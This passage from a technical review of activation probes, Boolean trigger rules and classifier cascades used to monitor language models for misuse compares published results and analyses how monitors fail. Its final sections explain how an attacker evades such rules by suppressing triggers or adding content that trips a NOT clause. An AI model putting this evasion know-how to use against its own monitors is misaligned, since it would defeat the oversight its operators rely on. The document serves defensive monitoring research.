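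Using few triggers lowers accuracy because some texts with opposite labels share the same trigger pattern. If 30 sad tweets and 20 other tweets share the pattern 0101, any classifier using only those triggers does best by calling all 50 sad, which gets 20 wrong. Adding up the size of the larger group for every pattern and dividing by the total number of texts gives the highest accuracy that any rule over those triggers could reach.

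More triggers reduce these collisions but create another problem, as Spanioli and David's figures for sad tweets show:

| Triggers | Different patterns | Tweets that share a pattern with an opposite label | Test tweets whose pattern appeared in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 95.1% | not reported |
| 16 | 1,178 | 51.7% | 53.6% |
| 32 | 2,119 | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| 128 | 2,289 | 0.2% | 6.8% |

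With 128 triggers, collisions almost disappear because nearly every one of the roughly 2,500 tweets has its own pattern. But most new tweets then have patterns that never occurred in training, so the monitor has to generalise from similar ones. So the 0.2% figure doesn't mean that 128 triggers would classify new tweets almost perfectly.

### Concepts and relations

Spanioli and David divide the tasks into two groups. In 13 of them, the answer depends mainly on which concepts appear in the text, as with sentiment or spam. In the other 11, it depends on how statements or ideas relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The five-gate Search circuits beat the SAE probe by an average of 2.57 points on the concept tasks and trailed it by 5.58 points on the relation tasks.

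The circuits' weakness on relations is more consistent than their lead on concepts, since they lost 10 of the 11 relation tasks. They won 9 of the 13 concept tasks, but nearly all of their lead came from sorting tickets, spotting sad tweets and identifying five-star reviews. On the other ten concept tasks, their lead averaged only 0.3 points. The circuits scored about the same as the best activation probes on concepts and 7.7 points lower on relations. The model's activations therefore contain information about relations that the small circuits don't capture.

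Part of the reason may be what SAE features represent. Girrbach and Akata interpret them as themes that add up to explain an activation. "The bank phoned the customer" and "The customer phoned the bank" have the same themes, so you can't tell from a list of themes who phoned whom. A standard SAE adds features together without modeling how they combine. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) try to address this in *PolySAE* by adding terms for pairs and triples of features.

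SAE features seem well suited to tracking subjects. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained classifiers on them to label each token with one of seven business topics. The training text came from another model, but the classifiers also worked on replies written by the monitored models, two small versions of Gemma 3. Inserting off-topic remarks, removing topics or reordering sections lowered their F1 score by at most five points out of 100.

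Even a feature for a simple concept can be tied to one language. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A rule that used this feature would also miss the French phrase, and an English test set wouldn't reveal the problem. GAVEL's detectors, which Rozenfeld and colleagues trained for each concept, worked better in Spanish and Mandarin than this feature did in French.

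A guardrail that has to tell advice from a warning faces something like a relation task. Consider two messages:

- "To keep your account open, read me the code we just sent you."
- "If a caller says you must read out a code to keep your account open, hang up."

Both messages could set off triggers for bank accounts, security codes and requests for personal details, but the first writer makes the request, while the second describes someone else making it. If the messages set off the same triggers, any rule over those triggers will give the same result for both. Spanioli and David didn't test this case, but their results suggest that a few SAE features would often not be enough to separate such messages.

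Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them, and other kinds of classifier have also missed it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested models on replies that corrected misinformation, which often repeat the false claim. GPT-4 wrongly classified 10.2% of these replies as misinformation, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 22.1%. Current models are probably better at this, but GPT-4 made these mistakes even though it could read the whole text.

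Switching to a learned probe isn't enough to fix the problem either. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for malicious prompts had learned to respond to trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, not to whether the request was harmful. Simple methods based on short word sequences did about as well. A more promising fix is the phishing rule's fourth trigger, which detects talk about scams. GAVEL's design would let an owner train it on scams paired with warnings about the same scams. GateWatch could use such a trigger only if an SAE already had a suitable feature.

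### Running a thousand rules at once

GateWatch's clearest advantage is that its rules take little compute to run. Before the model starts, the system lists the features its rules need and removes duplicates. As each layer runs, GateWatch computes only those features and compares them with their thresholds. It stores one bit for "fired anywhere" and a two-bit counter for "fired at least twice", so it doesn't have to store the activations.

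Evaluating a rule takes a single lookup. Five two-input gates can combine at most six triggers, and six triggers have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. A 64-bit number can therefore store the rule's output for every pattern.

Spanioli and David ran 1,000 monitors of each type alongside Gemma-2-9B on one graphics processor. All of them used every layer and token. Throughput is the amount of text the model produced per second, as a share of what it produced without monitors:

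| 1,000 monitors | Throughput | Memory for weights | Memory per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GateWatch circuits | 97.1% | 27 MiB | 0.98 KiB |
| Logistic regression, layer by layer | 95.8% | 287 MiB | 3.9 KiB |
| Small neural networks | 81.3% | 4,594 MiB | 588 KiB |
| SAE probes, needed features only | 66.1% | 1,541 MiB | 439 KiB |

Boolean logic accounts for little of the saving. Over 99.9% of a circuit's memory holds the weights needed to compute its few features, and the rule takes eight bytes. Logistic regression came close to GateWatch's speed when it also processed each layer as that layer ran. When the monitors used only the last token at layer 20, logistic regression was slightly faster, with 98.1% throughput compared with GateWatch's 97.6%.

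These measurements cover computational overhead, not detection. Only 48 of the 1,000 circuits were real, and the rest were copies with different features. Most of the other monitors had random weights when they used every layer. The accuracy tests used fixed texts from benchmarks instead of live conversations, and nobody tried to evade the rules.

If 1,000 rules run together, each rule's FPR must also be at most 0.001% to guarantee an FPR of at most 1% for the whole set. Certifying that limit for one rule with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 harmless texts without a false alarm, while GateWatch's largest test sets have 3,975 texts across both classes. Spanioli and David report accuracy, from which we can't tell whether a rule meets the limit.

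Hard thresholds make it harder to stay within such a small false-alarm budget. When Spanioli and David ran the same circuits in two different software systems, 14 of 7,014 answers (0.2%) changed, which they attribute to rounding near the thresholds. That rate is 200 times the false-alarm budget of a single rule, although many benchmark texts may be closer to a threshold than ordinary traffic is.

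## Learned probes and classifiers in deployment

The learned classifiers in the GAVEL and GateWatch tests were baselines. Google and Anthropic have put far more work into monitors for their own products, and each published a detailed account in January 2026. These accounts are a better test of Rozenfeld and colleagues' claim that activation monitors trained on broad misuse data have poor precision.

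### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes check the user's prompt using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The small training set contained 1,928 attack prompts, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

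The main difficulty was combining the scores of individual tokens into one score for a prompt that could be a million tokens long. Suppose someone hides a 50-token attack in 900,000 tokens of code, and the attack's tokens score 10 while all the others score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score finds the attack, but then a single harmless token that scores too high can cause a false alarm. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others, the monitor would flag 59% of harmless prompts of this length.

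In tests, a linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. A probe that added up the highest scores from 20 separate scoring functions missed none of them, but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise. A small neural network processes each token's activation, the probe takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and the highest average becomes the prompt's score. This design handled long prompts well despite being trained only on short ones. Training an older design directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

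The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each prompt and judged whether it was an attack.

| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged (FPR)** | | |
| Ordinary short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding prompts with very long context | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long conversations about cybersecurity | 11.5% | 19.7% |
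| **Attacks caught (TPR)** | | |
| Short attacks | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | 57.5% | 79.4% |

The probe performed about as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Some of the rates are imprecise. The 11.5% for harmless conversations about cybersecurity is probably seven out of 61, since every published figure for that category is a multiple of 1/61.

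Neither monitor could safely block prompts by itself. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack and the rest were ordinary short coding prompts, the probe would raise about 77 false alarms for every correct one. Kramár and colleagues also tried giving missed attacks a fifth of the weight when choosing the threshold. The same design then flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, but caught 83% of short attacks and 30% of the rewritten ones.

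### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham and colleagues describe monitors for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their linear probe uses activations from every layer of the model, and it performed worse when it used fewer layers.

The training data are artificial conversations based on a written description of what the model may and may not discuss. A larger classifier gave each conversation a probability of being harmful, and the probe learned to reproduce that probability. These labels cover whole conversations, but the probe must score the conversation after each token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared part.

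Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's score for it. The shared sentences have low scores, so they hardly count. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation counts heavily, because in live use it would cut off the rest of the reply. The probe also averages scores over 16 tokens during training and uses a running average in live use.

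Cunningham and colleagues tested this probe on about 7,000 attempts by people paid to break the safeguards, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attempts got a harmful answer past it. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then refuses if a weighted sum of both scores is high enough. The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

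| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

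No attack on the final system got detailed answers to all eight questions in about 1,700 hours of attempts. The difference in vulnerability rates could be due to chance. If the first and last systems in the table were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities in the newer system's share of the attempts.

The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. The rate includes any correct refusals, so it is close to an upper limit on the FPR. The system would refuse 500 of every million exchanges. If 100 of those million were harmful and it caught them all, one refusal in five would be correct. GAVEL does far worse, with an FPR of 8.8% on UltraChat. At the same base rate, fewer than one in 900 of its alarms would be correct.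 Some of this gap is probably due to the topics covered, since ordinary users rarely discuss anything resembling nerve agents, while GAVEL's nine rules cover common activities such as shopping and politics.

### A cascade as a Boolean rule

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute selects the exchanges that a more compute-intensive monitor will check. Anthropic's system refuses only if the first monitor, a probe, scores above one threshold and a weighted sum of both monitors' scores exceeds another. The rule is therefore a Boolean AND of two learned detectors.

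Google's cascade, described by Kramár and colleagues, passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini. The rule is H OR (L AND G), where L means the score is above the lower threshold, H means it is above the upper one, and G means Gemini classifies the prompt as an attack. This is equivalent to L AND (H OR G), because H can't be true unless L is. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

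The main benefit of using a probe is that it reduces compute. In Anthropic's earlier cascade, the small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and sent it about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. This eightfold reduction matches the one that Cunningham and colleagues report.

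Requiring two detectors to flag an exchange seems to have done little to reduce false alarms. The single exchange classifier refused 0.038% of real traffic, and the earlier cascade refused 0.036%, even though its first stage passed only 10% of traffic to the second. If the two stages made independent errors, the cascade should have refused about a tenth as many harmless exchanges as the single classifier. The comparison isn't exact, because the classifiers came from different versions of Haiku and some refusals were presumably correct. Still, it suggests that the two stages mostly make mistakes on the same harmless exchanges, as triggers on a shared topic do.

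Because the rule is an AND, the system can never refuse an attack that the probe doesn't escalate. If the probe escalated 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage alone would catch 95%, the cascade would catch between 93% and 95%. Anthropic keeps these misses rare by setting the probe's threshold low. The probe escalates about 110 exchanges for each one the system refuses.

Adding the two scores also helps. On the red-teaming data, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. A team using AND to reduce false alarms should likewise look for detectors that work in different ways.

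### Monitoring long sessions

False alarms build up over the many steps of an AI agent's session, as they do in a long conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) uses data from deployed systems and tests probes on 6,282 recorded agent sessions, which contain about 117,000 labelled sections, or 19 per session. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sections and its errors were independent, it would interrupt 17% of harmless sessions of that length. Because a single false flag can interrupt a session, the paper sets thresholds using whole sessions.

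Live monitors can also fail for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes on live traffic. Some probes can stop a request before the next token, while others run in the background so that they never delay the reply. A background probe loses data if it falls behind. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. Boolean rules have the same weakness because they need the same activations.

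### Unfamiliar data and surface cues

Probes can be very accurate on new examples from their training datasets and still fail on other datasets. Wang and colleagues found that probes had learned trigger words and instruction phrasing. They trained one on Llama-3.1-8B using harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless prompts from another. It was 99.5% accurate on held-out prompts from those datasets, but detected only 29% and 42% of the prompts in two other harmful collections. When asked directly, the same model classified more than 99% of the prompts in those collections as harmful, so the probe had failed to extract information the model could use.

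Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned instead by changing harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, such as "How to make a bread" in place of "How to make a bomb". A probe on the same Llama model wrongly flagged 79% of the altered requests from one dataset. The probe flagged only 4% after GPT-4o reworded them to remove the typical phrasing. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as one asking how to "kill" a computer process.

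These probes were trained on much narrower data than Google's or Anthropic's. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each dataset, and their probes used only the last token. The results show how badly a probe can fail when every harmful example comes from one source, but they don't predict the error rates of a production monitor. Google's probe flagged 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, which is high but far below 40%.

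A monitor's accuracy also depends on how it obtains its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify that message. The probe used the activation at the end of the instruction, and the system then discarded the instruction so it couldn't affect the reply. They tested each probe on a dataset not used to train it. The instruction improved AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 3.8 points out of 100 on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen.

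Asking the model to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B", without explaining what they meant, worked about as well as calling them "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin don't claim that their probe recognises harmfulness itself. The gain is also smaller than the 8 to 16 points of AUROC that classifiers of malicious prompts lost on unfamiliar datasets in earlier work by Fomin, which they cite.

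Thresholds can transfer even less well than rankings. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a simple probe from the difference between the average activations of rule-following and rule-breaking texts. When they left out one of eleven datasets and tested on it, the probe's mean AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.85 when they built it from the same dataset. A word-counting model also scored 0.73. With one fixed threshold for every domain, catching 95% of violations raised the FPR to between 77% and 94%. Like Gao's audit, this result shows that an owner has to check the threshold on the traffic the monitor will screen.

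### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five ordinary kinds of probe. SAE features are interpretable, which might make them a safer starting point if probes fail because they learn the wrong cues. The test covered 113 yes/no tasks, including the 24 that GateWatch later used. For each task, the researchers chose the best method on validation data and measured it on test data. They chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary probes alone.

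They then looked for difficult conditions in which SAE features might help. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half the examples. SAE probes brought no improvement on average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes. Turning feature values into yes/no signals didn't significantly help either.

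One result does favour simple rules. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single SAE feature often disagreed with the official labels, and many of those labels were wrong. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and contradicted a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was right more often than an SAE probe with 128 features, which in turn beat an ordinary probe. A one-feature rule has little capacity to fit mistakes in its training data. But the three classifiers were about equally accurate across all the sentences.

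Like single neurons, then, SAE features are mainly useful as triggers when there are no labelled examples for training a probe.

### After a model update

Only some model updates make a probe unreliable. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) found that some changes to a model's safety training collapse or rotate the activation pattern that separates harmful from harmless text, while others leave it intact. A linear probe measures along a fixed direction, so it could lose much of its accuracy after a rotation even if the model still represented the difference clearly.

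Retraining a probe can take little data. Sadhu and colleagues rebuilt theirs from ten new pairs of examples after fine-tuning the models, and its AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original. An owner still has to notice that the model has changed, rebuild the probe and reset its threshold before relying on it again. Text classifiers, such as the second stage of Anthropic's cascade, avoid this problem because they don't use the protected model's activations. The cascade is still vulnerable, because an outdated probe could fail to pass attacks on to the classifier.

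### Does the detector follow the written policy?

Companies also want monitors that enforce a particular policy, such as a limit on how long they may keep personal data. *AASE* (2026), from Google, reports AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 for probes that check three company policies. Sadhu and colleagues' audit (August 2026) shows why a high score doesn't prove that a detector follows the policy.

They started with a benchmark in which each case contains a rule and a scenario from one of 20 areas of regulation. They rebuilt their probe several times, changing what it received:

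| Text given to the probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 |
| Shuffled rule and scenario | 0.955 |
| Rule from a different area and scenario | 0.955 |
| Rule without a scenario | 0.563 |

Deleting or changing the rule made no difference to the accuracy of the probe or the other detectors tested, including guard models like the Llama Guard series. This was inevitable for some detectors, such as Llama Guard 3, which applies a fixed list of harms and has no input for a custom rule.

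This experiment can't separate a detector that ignores rules from a benchmark that doesn't require them. A word-counting model scored 0.931 on the scenarios alone, so their wording often gave away the answer. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark of 200 groups, each with two rules and two scenarios. An example with the same structure is:

| | Company kept the data for 400 days | Company kept the data for 30 days |
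|---|---|---|
| Rule: keep data for at most 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule: keep data for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Neither the rule nor the scenario alone is enough to predict the answer. A violation occurs when exactly one of two statements is true: "the rule sets a minimum" and "the company kept the data for more than 90 days". A linear classifier cannot compute this from the two statements' truth values, so a linear probe could succeed only if the model had already combined the rule with the scenario and represented the result in its activations.

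| Detector | AUROC | Groups with all four answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 6.25% |
| Sadhu and colleagues' probe, without retraining | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0% to 3.5% |
| Best probe trained on this benchmark | 0.67 | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0% to 0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.54 | 1% |
| Language model answering in one token | 0.51 | 0% |
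| Same language model reasoning step by step | 0.85 | 74% |

Latent Policy Guard is designed to apply whatever policy the user supplies. In one test, it identified the relevant clause in a list of policies more than 90% of the time. But in another, when Sadhu and colleagues replaced the relevant clause with one that permitted the same behaviour, the guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. Its citation would reassure an auditor even though the clause had little effect on the verdict.

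Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that did well. Sadhu and colleagues tried it on 40 of the 200 groups, with one prompt, and it used more computation than the one-token answer. The result proves that the benchmark is solvable, but methods other than written reasoning might also solve it.

Learned monitors can still be useful for policy work despite the audit's findings. If a policy never changes, a classifier can learn from examples which cases break it, as Anthropic's classifiers do with the company's written description of forbidden content. But the policy's text affects such a classifier only through its training data, so editing the policy doesn't change the classifier's verdicts until someone creates new examples and retrains it. A vendor who claims that a detector enforces a written policy should have to show that its verdicts change correctly when the policy does, which AUROCs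 like those reported for AASE don't measure.

### What an explicit rule fixes

A Boolean rule can express the data-retention example exactly: (maximum AND over 90 days) OR (minimum AND NOT over 90 days). The owner sets "maximum" and "minimum" to match the law, so the monitor doesn't have to detect them. If the law changes, the owner changes the setting, which reverses the verdict on every scenario. Because the formula is the policy, its verdicts can't be independent of the policy in the way that Latent Policy Guard's were.

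However, the rule now depends on detecting the trigger "over 90 days" correctly. A probe for this trigger would need to find the right dates in the text and check whether they are more than 90 days apart. If most of its positive training examples described careless companies, it might respond to signs of carelessness instead. The rule would then give the wrong answer for a careful company that kept data for 400 days, and its explanation would include the false claim that the 90-day limit had not been exceeded. An explicit rule therefore corrects how the conditions are combined, but the triggers can still have the same fault.

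A trigger is easier to test than a whole policy. An owner can write pairs of scenarios that differ only in the relevant fact, such as 30 days in one and 400 in the other, and check that the trigger's output changes. Independently varying other details, such as whether the company sounds careless, would show whether the trigger relies on them. If the trigger fails these tests, the owner can replace it with ordinary code that compares two dates, or with a language model that reasons step by step, and keep the rest of the rule.

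Running a reasoning model on every exchange would take a lot of compute, but a cascade could run it only when the triggers that need less compute are already true. If those triggers escalated 5.5% of exchanges, the rate for Anthropic's probe, the reasoning model would run on about one exchange in 18. The reasoning model would need testing too, since the one in the audit made at least one mistake in about a quarter of the groups.

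## What an attacker has to change to evade a rule

A Boolean rule raises an alarm only when its formula is true, so an attacker looks for the easiest change that makes the formula false while the text still does harm. How easy that is depends partly on the formula and partly on whether the text can do harm without activating the features in it.

### Counting the triggers that must fail

Suppose a harmful text makes all n of a rule's triggers true. To evade the rule, an attacker has to make at least one trigger false if the rule is an AND, and all n if it is an OR. If the rule requires at least k true triggers, the attacker has to make n − k + 1 of them false. With five triggers, that means one for the AND, three for "at least three of five" and five for the OR.

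Rules with several clauses take a little more work. Take this one, with all four triggers true:

(A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND D)

Suppose a rule fires when any of three clauses is true: (A and B), (A and C), or (B and D). To evade it, an attacker has to make at least one trigger false in every clause. No trigger appears in all three, so the attacker has to suppress at least two. Three pairs work: A with B, A with D, and B with C. If suppressing A takes 5 units of effort, B takes 3, and C and D take 1 each, these pairs take 8, 6 and 4, so the attacker will suppress B and C. The smallest set of triggers that includes at least one from every clause is called a minimum hitting set. Finding one is computationally hard in general, but a rule with ten triggers has only 1,024 possible sets to check.

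An owner can also find the attacker's options by rewriting the rule as an AND of ORs. The rule above is equivalent to (A OR B) AND (A OR D) AND (B OR C), which is false whenever both terms in any pair of brackets are false.

Adding a clause never makes a rule easier to evade, and can make it harder. If the owner adds the clause A AND D, suppressing B and C no longer works, and the easiest option is to suppress B, C and D, for a total effort of 5. Adding a trigger to an existing clause gives the attacker another way to disable that clause, so evasion becomes easier or stays equally hard. If the owner requires a fifth trigger, E, in every clause, the attacker can keep the rule from firing by suppressing E alone. An owner who adds triggers to reduce false alarms may therefore make the rule easier to evade.

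An attacker may need to make fewer changes than the hitting set suggests. If D is already false, so is the third clause, and suppressing A is enough. Attackers also affect triggers indirectly, by changing words, and one change can suppress several triggers. If B and C both respond to the same phrase, removing it suppresses both.

### Comparison with a weighted score

To evade a learned classifier that adds up graded signals, an attacker has to lower the total score below the threshold. Suppressing a single signal isn't enough unless that signal carries most of the weight.

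Suppose three detectors, A, B and C, give a harmful text scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. A Boolean rule flags the text if all three scores are above 0.5, and a weighted score flags it if their sum is above 1.6. Both flag this text, since its scores add up to 2.4. If an attacker lowers C to 0.4, the Boolean rule no longer flags the text. The weighted score still does, and would even if C fell to zero, because A and B add up to 1.8.

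However, if the attacker lowers all three scores to 0.52, the sum is 1.56 and the weighted score does not fire, while the AND still does. An attacker can therefore evade the AND by removing one signal completely, or the sum by reducing every signal a little. A counting rule such as "any two of three" is a compromise that would flag the text in both cases.

### Signals the harm can't do without

Most of the comparison so far depends on the assumption that the attacker could suppress any trigger and still do harm. A trigger is essential if the harm can't happen without it, and incidental if the attacker could drop it and still succeed. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, give the example of ransomware, which has to read and write most of the files on a disk, so its author can't easily avoid a detector for that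 behaviour.

An AND rule is as safe as an OR rule if every trigger in it is essential, because an attacker then can't make the rule false without giving up the harm. If even one trigger is incidental, the attacker can easily evade the AND by removing that trigger, whereas an OR is protected as long as at least one of its triggers is essential.

An owner usually can't be sure which triggers are essential. Suppose each of three triggers independently has a 20% chance of being one the attacker can do without. The attacker then has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of being able to evade the AND rule. The chance is about 10% for "any two of three" and 0.8% for the OR rule.

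Essential signals often raise false alarms. Backup software, for example, also reads and writes most of a disk. A rule's owner will be tempted to exclude such cases by also requiring an incidental signal, but an attacker will drop that signal to evade the rule. It may be safer to send every case that matches the essential signal to a slower, more accurate check.

Sometimes an owner can build an essential trigger out of incidental ones. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) discusses an attacker who replaces one Windows function for creating files with an equivalent one. The swap doesn't affect a detector that counts calls to either function. In a Boolean rule, this means replacing B with "B OR B′", where B′ covers the substitute. Incer and colleagues similarly merged two ways a program can load the same library. The trigger is essential only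 if the OR covers every substitute, so a new substitute would let the attacker evade the rule again.

### Why NOT is risky

If a rule contains NOT, an attacker may be able to evade it by adding content rather than suppressing a feature. The rule A AND NOT B is false whenever B is true, so the attacker can keep the harmful content and add something harmless that activates B. This is usually easier than removing material that the harm depends on.

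A rule built only from AND and OR is monotone, so turning on more triggers can never change its result from true to false. A linear classifier over yes/no triggers is also monotone if it has no negative weights. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, makes the same connection for neural networks, where forbidding negative weights amounts to learning a monotone Boolean function. A learned classifier can therefore resist added content in the same way as a rule, by treating no trigger as evidence of harmlessness.

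Gimenez and colleagues prove a general version. They call a detector robust if no change the attacker can make will turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. A detector is robust if its classifier is monotone and the attacker's changes can only raise the features. They also prove the converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitable features. The converse has limited practical use, because the detector's own verdict could serve as the feature and the theorem doesn't help anyone find better ones.

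NOT is safe when attackers can't make its trigger true, or can do so only with great difficulty. Incer and colleagues let a signature from a trusted company, such as Microsoft, count in a program's favour, because a malware author would struggle to get one. They accepted only signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their training data, and checked each signer by hand. These limits matter because Microsoft describes attackers who impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and an exception for any program with a valid certificate would have let their malware through. For a guardrail, "the user is a verified fraud trainer" is a reasonable exception if it comes from the account's records, but not if a trigger infers it from what the user writes.

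Forbidding NOT can also cause false positives. If a warning about a scam sets off every trigger that the scam does, any monotone rule that flags the scam also flags the warning, even if another trigger fires only on the warning.

### Monotone malware detectors

Incer and colleagues measured this on Windows programs. They kept the types of features that attackers could easily make more suspicious but not less, and dropped those that attackers could easily change in either direction, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They then trained a set of decision trees, constrained so that a more suspicious feature value could never lower the score.

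For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotone classifier caught 61.9% of malware on average, with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier that could use every feature caught 74.6%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security, though some of it comes from dropping features and some from the monotone constraint.

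Joining the monotone and ordinary classifiers with OR recovered most of the loss. At a false positive rate of about 1%, one such pair caught 73% of all malware, and its monotone classifier alone caught 56% of all malware. An attacker could still evade the detections that came only from the ordinary classifier. Microsoft adopted the idea in late 2018 and runs monotone classifiers alongside its ordinary ones. According to the company, one monotone classifier protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches.

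The guarantee doesn't cover changes in harmless programs. When Incer and colleagues used data from February 2014 to test classifiers trained in July 2013, the false positive rate rose from about 0.8% to more than 10% for both types of classifier.

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested monotone detectors against simulated attacks. They used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, training on the first year and testing on the last 30 months, with monthly updates. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. The strongest attacker knew everything about the detector.

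Herzog and colleagues varied two parts of their detector. The first combines the features, either by adding up their signals or by keeping only the strongest value of each signal. The second turns the result into a score, with or without negative weights.

| How the detector combines features | Negative weights in the final step | F1 without attacks | Detected malware that the strongest attacker disguised |
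|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Allowed | 37.8 | 100% |
| Strongest value | Allowed | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Sum | Forbidden | 36.3 | 0% |
| Strongest value | Forbidden | 38.4 | 0% |

Keeping the strongest value prevents added code from diluting existing evidence, but it barely slowed the attacker while the final step could still count some signals as evidence of harmlessness. Forbidding negative weights only in the final step isn't always enough either. In an older network whose earlier layers still had negative weights, harmless features cancelled harmful ones before they reached the final step, and the attacker disguised all the malware the network had detected.

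In a Boolean rule over learned triggers, the formula is the final step. Each trigger is itself a classifier, usually with negative weights, so added text could stop it from firing. A formula without NOT can't prevent that.

Adding code to a detected app did not let it evade any of the monotone detectors in the study, but these detectors had lower F1 scores than comparable ordinary ones. The scores were lower by about 4% for the summing detector in the table and by up to 65% for a monotone version of the older network. This is partly because a monotone detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all of its features. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it used every feature. A more detailed set of triggers might similarly help a guardrail without NOT to separate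 scams from warnings.

Whether a monotone detector's lower F1 without attacks is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Without attacks, the best ordinary detector had an F1 of 48.1, compared with 38.4 for the best monotone one. When the attacker modified every malicious app and analysts labelled some of the results each month for retraining, the ordinary detector's F1 fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 if the attacker also tried to avoid the analysts' attention. The monotone detector's F1 stayed at 38.4.

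### Verifying more than one property

Monotonicity doesn't help against attackers who can remove or replace signals. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained classifiers with several guarantees at once. Their classifier is a hybrid of a Boolean rule and a weighted sum, made of AND clauses that each add a learned number to a score when true.

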